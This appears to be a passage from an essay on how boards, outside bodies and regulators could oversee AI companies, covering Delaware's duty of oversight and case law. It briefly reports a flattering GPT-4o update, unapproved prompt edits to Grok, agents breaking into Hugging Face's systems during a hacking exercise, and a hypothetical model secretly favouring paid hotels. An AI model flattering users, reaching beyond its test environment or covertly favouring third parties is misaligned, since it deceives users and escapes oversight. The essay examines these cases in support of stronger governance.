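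Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos want companies to go further and submit to an outside body. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post. They propose overseers who control their own membership, serve fixed terms and have funding the company can't take back. The overseers would apply standards that the company can't change at will, such as a charter or international human rights law. They would publish their decisions with reasons, and the company would have to obey some of them and respond publicly to the rest.

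The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and by its own count Meta has adopted roughly 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or part. Yoshino and Lemos naturally think well of the model, though they call it "far from perfect". Meta must obey the board on whether a particular post stays up, and the person who wrote the post usually knows that Meta removed it. The model is harder to apply to AI because a traveller who gets a biased hotel recommendation has nothing obvious to appeal. An outside body for AI would therefore need auditors and employees to bring it cases, and a right to see the prompts and reward signals behind an answer.

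Others would rely on the government. McCauley testified that the failures of OpenAI's internal governance were a reason for stronger regulation, because otherwise one chief executive could end up making decisions that affect the public, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Marquis would have state legislatures rewrite the rules for public benefit corporations. Delaware now requires these companies to report on their public benefit only every two years, and they don't have to publish the report. He wants measurable goals, annual public reports, independent audits and an ethics officer who can halt a product. The officer would still need protection from being fired by executives for halting their products.

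Defenders of ordinary shareholder control object that directors who must balance profit, users and humanity are accountable to no one, because they can justify almost any decision and courts will rarely question it. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made this argument about companies in general in 2020. It is a fair criticism of vague missions like Anthropic's commitment to humanity's long-term benefit. But ordinary shareholders would have no financial reason to stop a hidden change that earned $24m and that nobody was likely to discover. A narrower duty, such as a ban on secretly favouring anyone over the user, would give directors a clear rule without making them answer only to shareholders.

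### Directors' duty of oversight

Delaware law already requires directors to try to find out what is going wrong. This duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting and controls, or if they have one but consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. In 2021 a judge allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, and the case settled for $237.5m. After these cases, the directors of an AI company would be unwise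 to leave the safety of its models to management alone.

The duty has limits. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a huge cyberattack. The board had gone more than a year without discussing cybersecurity, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith. Courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk.

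The directors could be liable for allowing the hotel instruction if they knew that the company was secretly selling recommendations and that this was illegal deception. They probably wouldn't be liable if management kept the contract out of its reports and the board had a reasonable reporting system. If the favouritism were legal, the duty would hardly apply. Since 2023, Delaware courts have applied the duty to senior executives too, so an executive who deliberately ignored warnings about a model could be liable even if the directors never heard them.

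Users can't bring these cases. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, and any money recovered normally goes to the company. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so in practice only its directors or an attorney general could enforce its board's duties. The duty is useful mainly because it encourages boards to keep records. A board that wants to defend itself will ask for regular reports on changes to the company's models and keep minutes showing that it read them. Investigators can later use the minutes to establish what the directors knew.

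### Three incidents a board might have stopped

OpenAI's directors had little chance of learning about the GPT-4o update's problems in time, because the company withdrew the update within days, sooner than most boards can meet. But the Model Behavior team had objected before launch. A rule requiring staff to tell the Safety and Security Committee whenever management overruled that team would have given the committee a warning. The committee already had the authority to halt a release, though it might not have used that authority over flattery, which OpenAI did not yet treat as a reason to block a launch.

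xAI's directors had no warning of the May 2025 change to Grok. Three months earlier, after the unapproved edit about Musk and Trump, they could have insisted that a second person approve every change. Nobody has suggested that Musk wanted Grok to talk about South Africa in answers about baseball, so he would have had little reason to object to that rule. But directors who tried to block the instructions xAI added over the July 4 weekend would have been opposing Musk, who could replace them.

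The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal hacking exercise, when no release was awaiting the committee's approval. The committee's mandate covers model development as well as deployment, so it could probably have demanded a more secure test environment beforehand or a pause afterwards. But its stated power to halt a release doesn't explicitly extend to tests, and management could have used that gap to argue for continuing.

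Directors also couldn't have intervened while the agents were working, even with perfect information. A committee therefore has to decide in advance which tests need its approval, and leave emergency stops to named staff. It should require staff to tell its chair directly, within 24 hours, about any incident that reaches another organisation's systems. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in, but management made that decision. To find out whether the committee has real power, a regulator could ask when Kolter first heard about the incident, who told him, and whether OpenAI needed his approval to start training again.
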